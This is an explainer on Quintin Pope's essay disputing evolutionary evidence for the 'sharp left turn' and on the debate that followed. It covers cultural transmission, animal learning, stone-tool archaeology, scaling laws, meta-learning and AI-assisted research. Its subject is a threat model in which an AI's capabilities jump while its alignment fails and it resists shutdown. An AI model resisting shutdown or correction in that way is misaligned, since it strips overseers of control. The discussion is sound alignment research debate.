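# Quintin Pope's "Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn" and the replies to it

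## The sharp left turn and Pope's explanation of humanity's rise

The sharp left turn is a hypothetical event in which an AI's abilities jump suddenly and broadly but its alignment fails to carry over, so it no longer has the goals and behaviour its developers intend. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used the phrase in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) and took much of his evidence from human evolution. The AI researcher Quintin Pope replied in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that our evolutionary history provides no evidence about whether AI will take such a turn, and a long argument followed.

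Soares expects that some team will eventually build an AI that generalizes, meaning that it does well on problems unlike those in its training. He thinks it will generalize well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, and so to threaten the whole world more or less single-handedly, probably without specific training for its most skilled feats. He expects its good behaviour to prove shallow at the same time. Soares imagines a company whose AI pursues the goals its operators describe, answers moral dilemmas correctly and lets certain characters remove it from a game. The company concludes that alignment was easy. When the AI's abilities then increase sharply, what it learned about thinking accurately still works in new situations, but it is no longer willing to accept shutdown.

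Soares explains the asymmetry by arguing that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about accurate thinking. Those lessons share a simple logical structure, much as arithmetic underlies many facts about counting apples, so a learner can become generally competent from many starting points. He sees no similarly strong force pulling an AI's goals toward the ones its developers prefer. Competence also gives an AI a motive to resist shutdown, whatever its goals.

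The precedent is human evolution. Natural selection shaped apes for inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well an organism spreads its genes, counting the copies that relatives carry. Apes ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good, which served their fitness even though they could not reason about it. Humans can reason about fitness, but they still eat for pleasure, and they invented contraception. They also reached the Moon, although selection had never favored skill at rocket engineering, and built machines that far outdo other animals in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. On this reading, the one known case of evolved general intelligence contains both parts of the hypothesis, a sudden gain in ability and goals that did not match what selection had optimized for.

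Soares knew of the reply that humans pulled ahead simply because they invented culture, but he declined to argue the point there. Pope's essay develops a version of that reply in detail.

### Optimizers inside optimizers

In machine learning, an optimizer is a process that adjusts something step by step to improve its score on some measure. The usual optimizer for neural networks is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The network processes a batch of examples, then a program calculates how each of the network's numerical weights contributed to the errors and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces them. The cycle repeats with another batch.

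Natural selection is a very slow optimizer that works on genomes, and it produced the brain, which does its own learning. Pope calls evolution the outer optimizer, meaning the process that shapes a learner, and calls the brain's learning the inner optimizer. Several readers misunderstood the second term. In the comments on the essay, Pope explained that it means the brain's update rule, the process that changes connections between neurons to predict sensory input better and gain more reward, and not the intelligence or values that a person ends up with.

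In these terms, the worry is that SGD will produce something inside the AI that gains abilities much faster than SGD can add them, just as evolution produced humans, whose civilization advanced much faster than their genes. One commenter objected that this narrows Soares's thesis, which is about what any mind can do once it reaches roughly human level, however it gets there. The objection has some force, because Soares's argument that learners are drawn toward competence but not toward good goals doesn't depend on the comparison with human evolution. Pope's essay mainly addresses the historical evidence, which was a large part of what persuaded many readers.

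### The prize and the replies

The essay became prominent through a contest run by the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which in March 2023 asked for new considerations that might change its views on when transformative AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 submissions and six winning entries. Pope won one of the two $50,000 first prizes. The prizes totaled $225,000, according to Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners*. The judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries, and Schukraft wrote that they liked some entries for arguing crisply toward conclusions they did not share.

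Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain learns and what that implies for AI, and Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, both replied in the essay's comment thread in 2023. Kulveit followed with a full post in October, after the prize. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) also responded that October, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, and Pope replied with a comment longer than the post. In January 2025, Byrnes reviewed the wider debate in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*.

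### What happens to learning at death

Pope's explanation turns on a difference between two life cycles.

| Stage | Other animals | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Life | The generation learns, in many billions of small steps | The generation learns, in many billions of small steps |
| Transmission | Only genes reach the young | Genes reach the young, and so does part of what their elders learned |
| Death | All the learning disappears | Some of the learning survives |
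| Selection | The balance of inherited traits shifts slightly | The balance of inherited traits shifts slightly |

An animal in the left-hand column may spend its life working out where to find water in a drought, but it dies without passing this on, and its young have to start over. Human children have better material to learn from because their elders pass on the useful parts of a lifetime's experience. Pope compares this to knowledge distillation, a technique in which one neural network learns from the outputs of another.

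It is natural to suppose that a sudden rise in what humans could do required a sudden improvement in human brains. Pope denies this, and a little algebra shows why. Let *g* be what natural selection adds to a species' inherited abilities in each generation, and let *L* be what a generation learns during life. Without culture, the abilities of generation *n* come to roughly

*gn + L*.

The learning counts once, however many generations go by. A somewhat better brain makes *L* somewhat larger and lifts every generation by a fixed amount, but progress from one generation to the next still crawls along at *g*. Now suppose that a fraction *f* of each generation's learning enters a lasting common stock. The total becomes

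*gn + fLn + L*,

and progress per generation rises from *g* to *g + fL*. If *L* is enormous compared with *g*, even a tiny *f* transforms the rate. Brains can improve smoothly the whole time, and history will still show a sharp bend at the point where the stock begins to grow.

The word "lasting" matters because Pope's account needs each generation to pass on enough knowledge for the total stock to keep growing. If each generation passed on only a fixed share of the stock, the total would level off once people lost old knowledge as fast as they gained new knowledge.

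So on Pope's account, the bend shows that an enormous amount of learning had been going to waste, not that minds become suddenly powerful once they cross some threshold of intelligence. In the comment thread, he described the change in machine-learning terms: "the experiment stopped being quite as stupidly wasteful of compute", where compute means computing resources. Such a situation is called a resource overhang, a large stock of unused or wasted resources that one change could suddenly put to use.

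Pope later stated the claim more carefully in a reply to Kulveit. Pope wrote that individual brains may have changed little between ancestral humans and us, while the amount and quality of material available for teaching each new generation grew massively. Other conditions may also have been necessary, such as a favourable environment, a habit of paying attention to one's fellows, and life on land. The overhang only has to have been necessary for the human jump, not sufficient, because a process without such an overhang would then lack something the jump required.

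### How much faster than genes?

To support this account, Pope estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. Pope assumes that a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds. At two updates a second, which Pope considers conservative, one brain makes roughly 1.2 billion updates in that time, while natural selection takes a single step. If only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns becomes a lasting part of the culture, that still leaves the equivalent of 120,000 updates per generation.

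Elsewhere Pope gives the disparity as about nine orders of magnitude, a factor of a billion. This larger figure is based on the number of brain updates before any loss in transmission. The discounted figure is the relevant one for judging how much faster progress became.

None of the inputs is a measurement, and the one that matters most is easy to miss. Counting updates against steps makes sense only if a brain update carries at least as much information as an evolutionary step. Pope thinks it probably carries more, because the brain is probably the stronger optimizer, but gives no figure for either. With *b* for the information in a brain update and *e* for the information in an evolutionary step, the full estimate is

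speed-up ≈ 1.2 billion × (1/10,000) × (*b/e*).

When *b* equals *e*, the answer is 120,000. If an evolutionary step carries 1,000 times more information than a brain update, the answer falls to 120. Culture's advantage would disappear only if an evolutionary step carried about 120,000 times more.

A ratio of 1,000 is not far-fetched. The two "steps" are very different things: a brain update happens in one head in half a second, whereas an evolutionary step sums up the births and deaths of a whole population over 20 years. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a ceiling on what such a step can add. They measured information by how far selection moves the probable genetic make-up of a population away from what it would be without selection. The gain per generation, in bits, can be no larger than

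*k × N × C*,

where *N* is the population size, *C* measures how much fitness varies among its members, and *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction or 2 where selection acts on both parents. *C* in turn cannot exceed the variance in relative fitness divided by the natural logarithm of 2. Take, purely for illustration, 10,000 sexually reproducing individuals with a fitness variance of 0.1. The ceiling comes out at about 2,900 bits per generation.

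Actual gains can be far below this upper limit. When selection is strong, much of its strength goes into speeding up a gene variant's spread, and little into making the variant more likely to take over. Hledík and colleagues found that weak selection can store up to *N* bits for each unit of *C*, while very strong selection may store only one. Still, their limit is much higher than the limits earlier researchers derived from models that left out chance, so it isn't safe to assume that evolution gains only about a bit per generation.

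The obvious method of measuring how much information evolution has put into the genome so far can't settle the matter. In *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, Peck and Waxman (2025) explain why it fails. The method counts the DNA sites where a mutation would typically do harm and assigns two bits to each, which gives at least 49 megabytes for humans. But genes interact, and in a model where every site affects every other, a genome of 5 million sites stops evolving after about 17 beneficial mutations. By then any single change does harm, so the method gives 10 million bits, even though nearly all of the random starting sequence is unchanged.

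The estimate could be wrong in either direction, since a brain update might also carry many bits. The number of bits doesn't measure ability, because much of what a brain learns, such as the way around a particular valley, may be of little use to later generations. These uncertainties don't change the direction of Pope's estimate. Even if it were a thousand times too high, culture would still be more than a hundred times faster than genes, enough to put a sharp bend in the record. The exact size matters more for the comparison with AI, because it is hard to think of anything that could suddenly make AI progress 100,000 times faster, whereas a 100-fold speedup would be much easier to reach.

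### The conditional

From this history Pope draws a conclusion with the form of a conditional:

1. If we understand the mechanism behind humanity's sharp left turn,
2. and that mechanism does not apply to AI development,
3. then we have no reason to cite evolution at all when forecasting how fast AI will develop, whether as evidence or as an illustration.

Pope's conclusion is only about what evolution can tell us. He still thinks a fast takeoff, a very rapid rise in AI capabilities, could happen in other ways, for example if AIs took over AI research. A sharp left turn would also require existing alignment to break during that rise.

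Critics dispute each step of the argument. Kulveit doubts that anyone understands the mechanism, and suspects that culture mattered more as a new evolutionary process than as a way to pass more information between generations. Byrnes argues that AI may still make a large jump of its own once systems can keep learning without new human-made data. Mowshowitz rejects the inference, arguing that a slower and steadier human history would have changed our expectations about AI. The next three sections examine the two premises and the inference in turn.

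## Do we understand why humans took off?

Pope's argument requires us to know what set humans apart, and Jan Kulveit doubts that we do. Kulveit's October post described the essay's account of human evolution as somewhere between "speculative" and "wrong".

According to Pope's essay, when a generation of animals dies, "all of the accumulated products of within lifetime learning are lost". Kulveit replied that evolution has produced many ways around this. Parents teach, and the young imitate them. Mothers pass on useful microbes, and their hormones affect offspring in the womb. Epigenetic inheritance passes on chemical marks that change how strongly genes act. Beavers leave dams behind. If passing on some learning is so useful that evolution has repeatedly produced ways to do it, it would be strange for an enormous gain of this kind to have gone unused until humans.

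Kulveit's main example is the mirror neuron, a brain cell that fires both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another animal do the same. About 10% of the neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex behave this way. Kulveit infers that monkeys can learn a lot of information by copying their parents, perhaps as much as the first human culture required.

That goes well beyond the finding. A neuron that responds to a familiar grasp may help a monkey recognize the grasp without helping it learn an unfamiliar sequence, and a count of neurons doesn't measure how much new skill a monkey can learn by watching. Humans also struggle to learn some skills this way. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* describes hafting, or attaching a stone blade to a handle, as extremely difficult to learn through observation alone.

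### What animals can learn from each other

Experiments on behavior are better evidence than mirror neurons. Two published in March 2024 tested whether animals can learn from others what they fail to invent themselves.

In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) built a puzzle box with sugar solution inside. A bee had to push aside a blue tab, for no reward, before it could push a red tab that uncovered the sugar. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two for 12 days and one for 24, and no bee opened one. Even the bees being trained as demonstrators wouldn't push the blue tab until the researchers put a temporary reward under it.

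The researchers then let 15 untrained bees forage alongside demonstrators for up to 13.3 hours each. Five learned the whole sequence, all with partners that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement. The five bees whose partners made two separate pushes all failed. Bridges and colleagues think the successful bees followed their partners so closely that they ended up squeezing through too, which would have let them learn without imitating anything.

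In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (2024), van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues gave two groups of chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia, 66 animals in all, a machine that dispensed peanuts. To use it, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open against a spring, put the ball in and push the drawer back. None managed it in three months. The researchers then trained one female in each group, and over the next two months 14 others learned to use the machine. All 14 had been nearby for at least nine successful attempts before learning. The researchers estimated that a chimpanzee that had observed ten successes would learn at least 5.6 times as fast as a comparable one that had observed none. But one chimpanzee was within 1.5 meters of 406 successes and never learned. The study leaves open whether the learners copied the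 technique itself or picked up simpler cues about what to use and where.

These results support Kulveit on an important point. Bees and chimpanzees can learn skills from each other that they don't invent in weeks or months of trying, so this ability can't be what makes humans special. Van Leeuwen and colleagues also doubt that social transmission in itself is what limits other species' cumulative culture, in which each generation builds on improvements made by earlier ones. Neither experiment tested for cumulative culture, since humans devised both tasks and trained the first animals to solve them.

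The bumblebees also illustrate Pope's side of the argument. They can copy a difficult skill, but most of what a colony learns is lost when the colony dies. In temperate regions a colony usually lasts one generation, and the young queens that survive it may have had little chance to learn from experienced workers.

### Culture as a second search

Kulveit suggests a different order of events. Ancestral humans may already have passed on about as much learning as was worthwhile. Some other change then made learning more valuable, after which evolution made humans better at passing it on. In that case, our unusual talent for passing on learning is a result of the takeoff and only weak evidence about its cause. Kulveit compares this to dogs. Chihuahuas are very different from wolves, but nobody thinks they arose because their ancestors had an unused stock of loyalty. Roughly ten thousand generations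 of genetic evolution in a world shaped by culture have obscured what came first.

The change may have been culture, which Kulveit regards as a second evolutionary process. Techniques and ideas vary, people copy some more than others, and the successful ones outlast the people who use them. This process searches across many brains at once, much faster than genetic evolution, and it found fire, symbolic communication and trade. Pope treats culture mainly as more information passing from one generation to the next, whereas Kulveit treats it as a new process that found advantages genetic evolution hadn't.

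Kulveit suggests that this process started when cultural items crossed "R>1". In the study of epidemics, *R* is the average number of new carriers that each carrier produces. Suppose 100 people know a technique and each passes it on to an average of 0.9 others before dying. After ten rounds, about 35 people know it, compared with about 259 if the average is 1.1. Slightly better copying, or a slightly more useful technique, can therefore allow a culture to spread when it would otherwise have died out.

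Kulveit also gives a more extreme example, a fantasy world in which any human ancestor who exactly repeats a certain string of 128 bits, about as much information as 16 typed characters, casts a spell that raises fitness by 50%. People had plenty of capacity to remember and teach something so short, but nobody knew the string.

Such a world is prone to sudden jumps because an almost correct string is worth nothing, while the right one spreads quickly once somebody finds it. If children reliably learn it from their parents, a 50% advantage takes the spell from one person in 10,000 to half the population in about 23 generations. Nothing about the population beforehand, including how much learning it wasted each generation, would have revealed that this was coming.

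This is a problem for Pope's first premise, that we understand the mechanism behind the human jump. Pope can check AI training for a large waste of learning and find none, but that would not rule out a missing string. Kulveit claims only that we know too little to rule out that human history worked something like the spell. The example does assume an all-or-nothing reward, which is unusual in technology, where even a badly made hand axe, for instance, still cuts.

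### Height and slope

Pope answered with a graph of how much information useful for a species' abilities builds up over generations. One line, for genetic information, rises slowly. A second line adds the information passed between generations by other means. In most animals, Pope argued, those other channels already carry about as much as they can, so the second line runs above the first but parallel to it. Each generation gets a fixed amount of extra information, but progress is still only as fast as genetic evolution. In humans the volume of culture keeps growing, so the second line gets steeper.

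In the notation used earlier, a saturated channel adds a constant to *gn + L*, and only a growing stock of knowledge adds the term *fLn*. This corrects the essay's overstatement of how much learning is lost at death. Animals do pass on some of what they learn, but on Pope's revised account those gains don't keep building on one another.

Research on culture gives this picture a good deal of support. In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) compared human culture with animal cultures, epigenetic inheritance and the effects parents have on their young. They concluded that other species also have cumulative change and accurate transmission, so neither is likely to explain human success. After considering seven other explanations, they settled on the open-ended scope of human culture. In Arizona State University's *What makes human culture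 unique?* (2024), Morgan explained that the other systems accumulate changes for a while, then run into constraints and stop.

Some animal traditions are still improving, so "saturated" is too strong as a general description. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* describes bighorn sheep that people moved into areas where earlier populations had died out. The sheep didn't migrate at first, but over decades and generations their migrations grew longer and individuals became better at finding fresh grass at higher altitudes. This improvement will presumably level off, because there is a limit to what the sheep can learn about one mountain range.

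Morgan and Feldman's explanation for the difference is less helpful to Pope. They suggest that other animals may have trouble imagining long sequences of actions, or goals nested inside other goals. Morgan's example is making breakfast, which involves getting out the pots, cooking and serving, each with its own steps. If they are right, other animals are limited by what they can think of doing, and a change in individual minds removed that limit in humans. That is closer to Soares's view than to Pope's suggestion that brains may have changed little. It remains a hypothesis, because comparing species doesn't show why their cultures stop where they do.

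Kulveit also objects to the idea of saturation, arguing that animals' channels for transmitting information are nowhere near full. On this view, animals transmit little because they lack a good code or because transmitting more isn't worth the effort. An ordinary voice call uses only a small part of what a telephone wire can carry, and a modem at each end can send far more through it. Language may have done something similar for brains. Kulveit adds that apes seem able to learn sign language with the brains they already have, although researchers dispute how much of what the apes learn counts as language.

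Pope replied that the essay was meant only to connect the speed of human progress to the amount of learning that brains do, not to explain why humans in particular took off. That connection required only that an overhang be necessary for the takeoff. Kulveit answered that the claim was getting vaguer and therefore easier to defend, and asked whether the energy stored in wood and released by fire also counts as a resource overhang.

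Any sudden gain draws on something previously unused, so if every unused resource counts as an overhang, a sudden gain requires one almost by definition. Pope would then have to show that AI has no large unused resource of any kind before concluding that AI capabilities won't jump suddenly. The narrower claim about learning lost between generations is much easier to check against AI training, but it is the claim Kulveit disputes.

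### When did the line bend?

Jacob Cannell replied to Kulveit that the threshold was symbolic language. He argued that without it, none of Kulveit's channels can carry much general knowledge about the world, and that civilization requires each generation to pass on enough new knowledge to exceed what is lost when people die. Kulveit took this as support for his own view, because language is a new kind of code and could have caused a sudden change.

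Another commenter dated the change to the origin of our species, about 300,000 years ago. The commenter claimed that Neanderthal toolmaking made no progress in half a million years and that Neanderthals must therefore have reached the limit of what they could pass on, while *Homo sapiens* has been accelerating ever since it appeared.

The archaeological record doesn't fit this neatly. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the steps needed to make stone tools and dated the start of cumulative culture to about 600,000 years ago. They studied 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *a critical boom in technology*. They compared these with tools made by other primates, by inexperienced people and by random flaking, none of which requires cumulative culture. The ranges below come from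 Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), except the range for the oldest tools, which comes from ScienceAlert.

| Tools | Steps |
|---|---|
| Comparison tools, without cumulative culture | 1–6 |
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2–4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4–7 |
| After about 600,000 years ago | 5–18 |

Neanderthal tools took 9 to 13 steps to make, which overlaps with the range for *Homo sapiens*. Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* notes that some Neanderthal points were more complex than the blades our species made at around the same time. Paige (2022), in *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, examined 1,197 collections of tools and found no qualitative difference in complexity between Neanderthals and modern humans of the Pleistocene, which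 ended about 12,000 years ago.

This evidence undermines the claim that our species had a visibly greater capacity for culture from the start, though it doesn't prove that Neanderthal tools improved over time. Even Wynn, who argues in Science News' *In the Neandertal Mind* that Neanderthals failed to build quickly on their innovations, says that modern humans only began to build quickly on theirs around 50,000 years ago. A long period without progress also doesn't show that a channel is full, because there may have been few inventors or little need for better tools.

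The date of 600,000 years is uncertain. In an earlier study, Paige concluded that hominins, the human branch of the ape family, relied on cumulative culture by about two million years ago. The study's best estimates for a later acceleration fell within the past million years, but Paige warned that dating errors and the large number of recent sites could distort them. The anthropologist Alex Mesoudi told Scientific American that ropes, nets and wooden structures may have come earlier and left no trace.

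If cumulative culture began 600,000 years ago, about 30,000 generations have passed since then. For most of that time, change was modest by modern standards. The most complex stone tools went from taking 7 steps to make to taking 18. The number of steps is a crude measure of ability, but this slow start is hard to reconcile with a jump that came as soon as learning could accumulate. Pope could answer that the share of learning that survived was tiny until much later, but he would then need another explanation for why that share rose.

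Some commenters therefore place the real turn at farming, about 12,000 years ago, or at industry. One argued that early *Homo sapiens* had only a moderate advantage over other hominins, and that evolution may have spent the next 250,000 years reorganizing a newly enlarged brain. The same commenter pointed out that farming arose independently in six places. This counts against explaining farming by a single lucky discovery like Kulveit's spell, since six groups are unlikely to have had the same rare accident within a few thousand years. Farming's late start also leaves a gap in Pope's account. He explains well why accumulated learning can outpace genetic evolution, but not why it took so long to do so, when people had already been passing on complex skills for a very long time. If we don't know what triggered the change in humans, it is harder to rule out a similar trigger in AI.

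## Does AI development lack a comparable jump?

Pope's second premise is that AI development doesn't waste a large amount of learning that could suddenly be put to use, even if human evolution did. Pope argues this mainly from how developers use their computing power. For each small step evolution took, each brain made about a billion updates, and almost none of the results were kept. A developer who copied this would train millions of small models with slightly different designs, delete them all, and use their scores to adjust the next batch. Developers instead put most of their computing power into one large training run, because that is the best way they know to get a capable model for a given budget.

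AI developers start each new model from scratch, which is a little like a generation dying, but there isn't much old work to save because each leading model uses several times more computing power than the one before. If each model uses *r* times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used at most 1/(*r* − 1) times as much as the newest. With *r* = 10, that is about 11%. Even with *r* = 2, recovering all past computation would at most double what the newest model has, whereas Pope estimated that culture produced a speed-up of about 100,000 times.

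Pope's main example is GPT-4. A model that size was too expensive to tune by trial and error, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), so the company tuned its methods on small models and extrapolated. It fitted the curve

*L(C) = aC^b + c*,

where *L* is the model's error in predicting the next piece of text, *C* is the computing power used in training, and *c* is the error that no amount of computing power removes. The curve, fitted to models that used up to 10,000 times less computing power, accurately predicted GPT-4's final error. Pope doubts that all of OpenAI's tuning together cost as much as the final run. That is a guess, since OpenAI published no totals, and a thousand trial runs at a thousandth of the cost would equal the final run. But that would still be a ratio of one to one, against billions to one for evolution.

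The same report is weaker evidence that AI won't gain abilities unexpectedly. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems, but it left out the 15 hardest, and the method required problems that every small model had solved at least once. It therefore can't predict an ability that no small model has. OpenAI wrote that some abilities remained hard to predict. On one task, performance had fallen as models got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

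### An experiment with two learning loops

Some AI training does have two levels, as evolution does. Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML) prepares a neural network to learn new tasks from a few examples. An inner loop adjusts the network's starting weights for one task in a few steps. An outer loop then changes the starting weights so that the next round of adjustments will work better. Pope estimates that the inner loop uses 10 to 40 times as much computing power as the outer loop, and argues that later research found most of the inner loop's computation unnecessary.

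In that research, *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (2019), Raghu, Raghu and colleagues asked whether the inner loop learns anything or just reuses what the outer loop has already found. Their networks had four layers that extracted features from an image and a final layer, the head, that chose a label. Each test task had five unfamiliar kinds of image, with one or five labeled examples of each. The researchers stopped the inner loop from changing various parts of the network.

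| What the inner loop could change | Accuracy, one example | Accuracy, five examples |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| All layers in training, only the head in testing | 46.3% | 61.0% |
| Only the head, in training and testing | 46.7% | 61.5% |
| Only the head in training, nothing in testing | 48.0% | 62.2% |
| Nothing in training or testing | 38.3% | 43.0% |

Pope was right that most of the inner loop could be removed with little loss. He added that researchers could even remove it entirely, but that is true only after training. A network trained without any inner loop did no better on the five-example tasks than one with random, untrained features, which scored 43.2%. Restricting the loop to the head also gave only a modest speedup, making each training step 1.7 times faster.

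A later paper, *BOIL* (2020), describes the opposite design, which freezes the head and forces the inner loop to change the rest of the network. *Meta-ticket* (2022) reports that this design beat both MAML and the head-only version when the test tasks came from a different domain. The inner loop may therefore matter more when a task is really new, which is the case Soares worries about. Raghu and colleagues also used an inner loop of only five steps in training. Their experiment fits Pope's view that researchers had found no use for an enormous inner loop, but it doesn't show what one would do.

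### What would it take to repeat evolution's jump?

Pope lists three things an AI developer would have to do to get a sharp left turn for the same reasons humans had one:

1. Deliberately create a very obvious inner optimizer whose objective makes no mention of human values.
2. Give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer optimizer.
3. Let it run with no supervision, limits or interventions from the outer optimizer.

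The arrangement omits human values, just as the brain's learning makes no direct reference to inclusive genetic fitness. Pope thinks the arrangement would be a terrible idea even for a developer who cared only about capabilities.

Mowshowitz thought the conditions on the list were far stricter than necessary. He argued that an inner optimizer is just as dangerous if it appears by accident, and that GPT-4 arguably contains some already, because predicting what people write involves simulating people who pursue goals. Leaving human values out of the objective wouldn't be an unusual mistake, since nobody knows how to specify them exactly. He saw no reason the inner optimizer would need billions of times more optimization power, since being better at the things that matter should be enough. He also thought supervision could be present but too weak. For example, natural selection still acts on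 human cultures, and those that discourage having children tend to stay small, but this hasn't made people care about spreading their genes.

Pope answered that Mowshowitz had misread the list, which covers only sharp left turns with the same cause as the human one. Other kinds of misalignment, he said, may need much less. Mowshowitz accepted the clarification but still couldn't see why the parallel required a deliberate act, given that evolution does nothing deliberately.

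Pope's answer is consistent, but showing that nobody meets the three conditions rules out only a repeat of the human jump, not jumps with other causes. Byrnes pressed this point in the comments and suggested treating the whole world as the outer optimizer, with many companies each starting fresh training runs. Pope replied that no developer would suddenly get 100,000 to a billion times more computing power than any before it. Byrnes called this something of a straw man, because a better algorithm could produce a qualitatively better model without that increase. Pope agreed that jumps from better algorithms were more likely.

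A later commenter asked whether newer training methods had met the conditions. Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In reinforcement learning, developers reward the chains that lead to good answers, so a model can do a lot of thinking between training signals. The commenter suggested that extremely long chains on hard problems come close to meeting all three conditions.

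Another reader replied that training can act on the contents of the chain as well as on the final answer, whereas evolution can't write an animal's experiences into its offspring's genes. The model also starts each time with its existing weights, which already contain some representation of human values. The same reader expected developers to move away from chains written in human language, which would make the reasoning harder to supervise. Pope took no part in the exchange.

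The difference in scale also supports the reply. A chain might have 100,000 word-pieces, while Pope assigns 1.2 billion updates to a human generation, about 12,000 times as many. Writing the chain also doesn't change the model's weights, so it is closer to a long stretch of thought than to a lifetime of learning. But a developer who rewards only the final answer leaves the intermediate steps unsupervised, so the commenter has a point about that condition.

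### AIs that speed up AI research

Pope names two feedback loops that could still cause a fast takeoff. AIs could contribute to AI research, with progress speeding up sharply around the time their contributions exceed those of humans. Or AIs could seek out their own training data. To improve at bioengineering, for example, an AI might run a very fast cycle of gathering and analyzing biological data.

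Pope expects either loop to produce a smaller jump than culture did, because neither would suddenly release an optimizer many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. He also thinks the gains would be less general. He argues that humans became good at so many things because science and culture kept widening what each generation could learn from, and that an AI would likewise have to collect new data from each new field. Developers can also study early versions of both loops in existing systems.

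Pope rated the resemblance to culture as low for AI research and moderate for data gathering, but Mowshowitz saw much closer parallels. He compared AIs that improve AI research to humans working out how to train other humans, and AIs that create their own data to parents preparing lessons for their children. He argued that many copies of a human-level researcher, running at machine speed, ought to accelerate progress by orders of magnitude. Agricultural civilization lasted millennia, industrial civilization centuries and the information age decades. A takeoff lasting a few years at most would continue the pattern, and Mowshowitz considered that sharp enough.

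Another commenter gave an example of how waiting for experiments could slow the research loop. Suppose a person takes a week to design an experiment with a 50% chance of success, while an AI takes an hour to design one with a 75% chance. If each experiment is a three-week training run, the AI gets only about twice as many successes per day as the person. Running more copies of the AI helps only if there are enough chips for their experiments.

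Anthropic (September 2026), in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, gave some direct evidence about this loop. It estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. That is a very fast change in who does the work, but research can speed up by much less. If the 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. On the same assumptions, a tenfold speed-up would require AI to take over 90% of the work, and a hundredfold speed-up 99%. Most of the acceleration would therefore come late, as the last human bottlenecks disappeared.

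Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026). Things may have changed within weeks, or he may have meant something looser than a measured acceleration.

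So far this fits Pope's expectation of a gradual start. It doesn't test his prediction about the size of the jump, because AI had not clearly passed the point where he expected the sharp bend at either company.

### Generation, selection and accumulation

Byrnes objects that Pope left out most of what makes culture powerful. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes divides progress into generating new ideas, selecting good ones, and open-ended accumulation, in which new ideas build on earlier successes. Evolution does all of this with genes, and scientists do it when they propose theories, reject the bad ones and write better textbooks for their students.

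Byrnes thinks Pope's essay covers only the generation of ideas, in which Byrnes includes passing them on. Humans pass on a great many ideas and other animals very few, and language models already resemble humans in this respect. An AI that can only generate and pass on ideas may keep up with human knowledge and add a little to it, especially if people judge the ideas. If it could also judge ideas itself and keep building on the good ones, it might go as far beyond us as we have gone beyond ancient Egypt.

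Byrnes calls this ability autonomous learning. If you lock mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper, they come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, also improved this way, going from beginner to superhuman within days. In 2023 Byrnes proposed that a similar breakthrough in language models could cause a fast takeoff.

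Pope replied that such learning requires the system to be better at recognizing good work than at producing it. The system can then produce many attempts, train on the best ones and repeat. The process stops helping when the system's scores no longer track the real quality of the attempts.

Suppose a model gets 100 of 10,000 attempts right, and its judge passes all of those along with 5% of the wrong ones. The judge approves 595 attempts, of which 17% are right, up from 1%. But if the judge always passes the same mistakes, a second round won't remove any of them, and the model will have learned to make them. Chess and formal proof avoid this problem because their rules provide a perfect judge. Pope pointed out that nobody has an equally reliable and easy test for scientific theories or military strategies.

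Byrnes agrees about the gap but thinks Pope underrates human judgment, which can improve without a perfect external check. People developed mathematics for centuries without computer proof checkers, by learning which ideas made sense. He also objects to the idea that an AI's progress would depend on how much new data it collects. Some scientists make far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement, and published papers often contain useful data that nobody has analyzed well. Byrnes concedes that there is some truth to the complaint that fields without clear tests, such as moral philosophy, have made little progress.

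### What AI could do by late 2026

In January 2025 Byrnes wrote that AI hadn't autonomously proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture, though he warned that this might soon be out of date. That changed in May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. In November OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path along the edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional shape with flat faces, as Sophie Huiberts (November 2026) described in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*.

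These results show that AI can go well beyond existing human knowledge in at least one field. They are weaker evidence about whether it can do so without an outside judge, because mathematics has unusually reliable ones. For instance, nine mathematicians verified the disproof of Erdős's conjecture.

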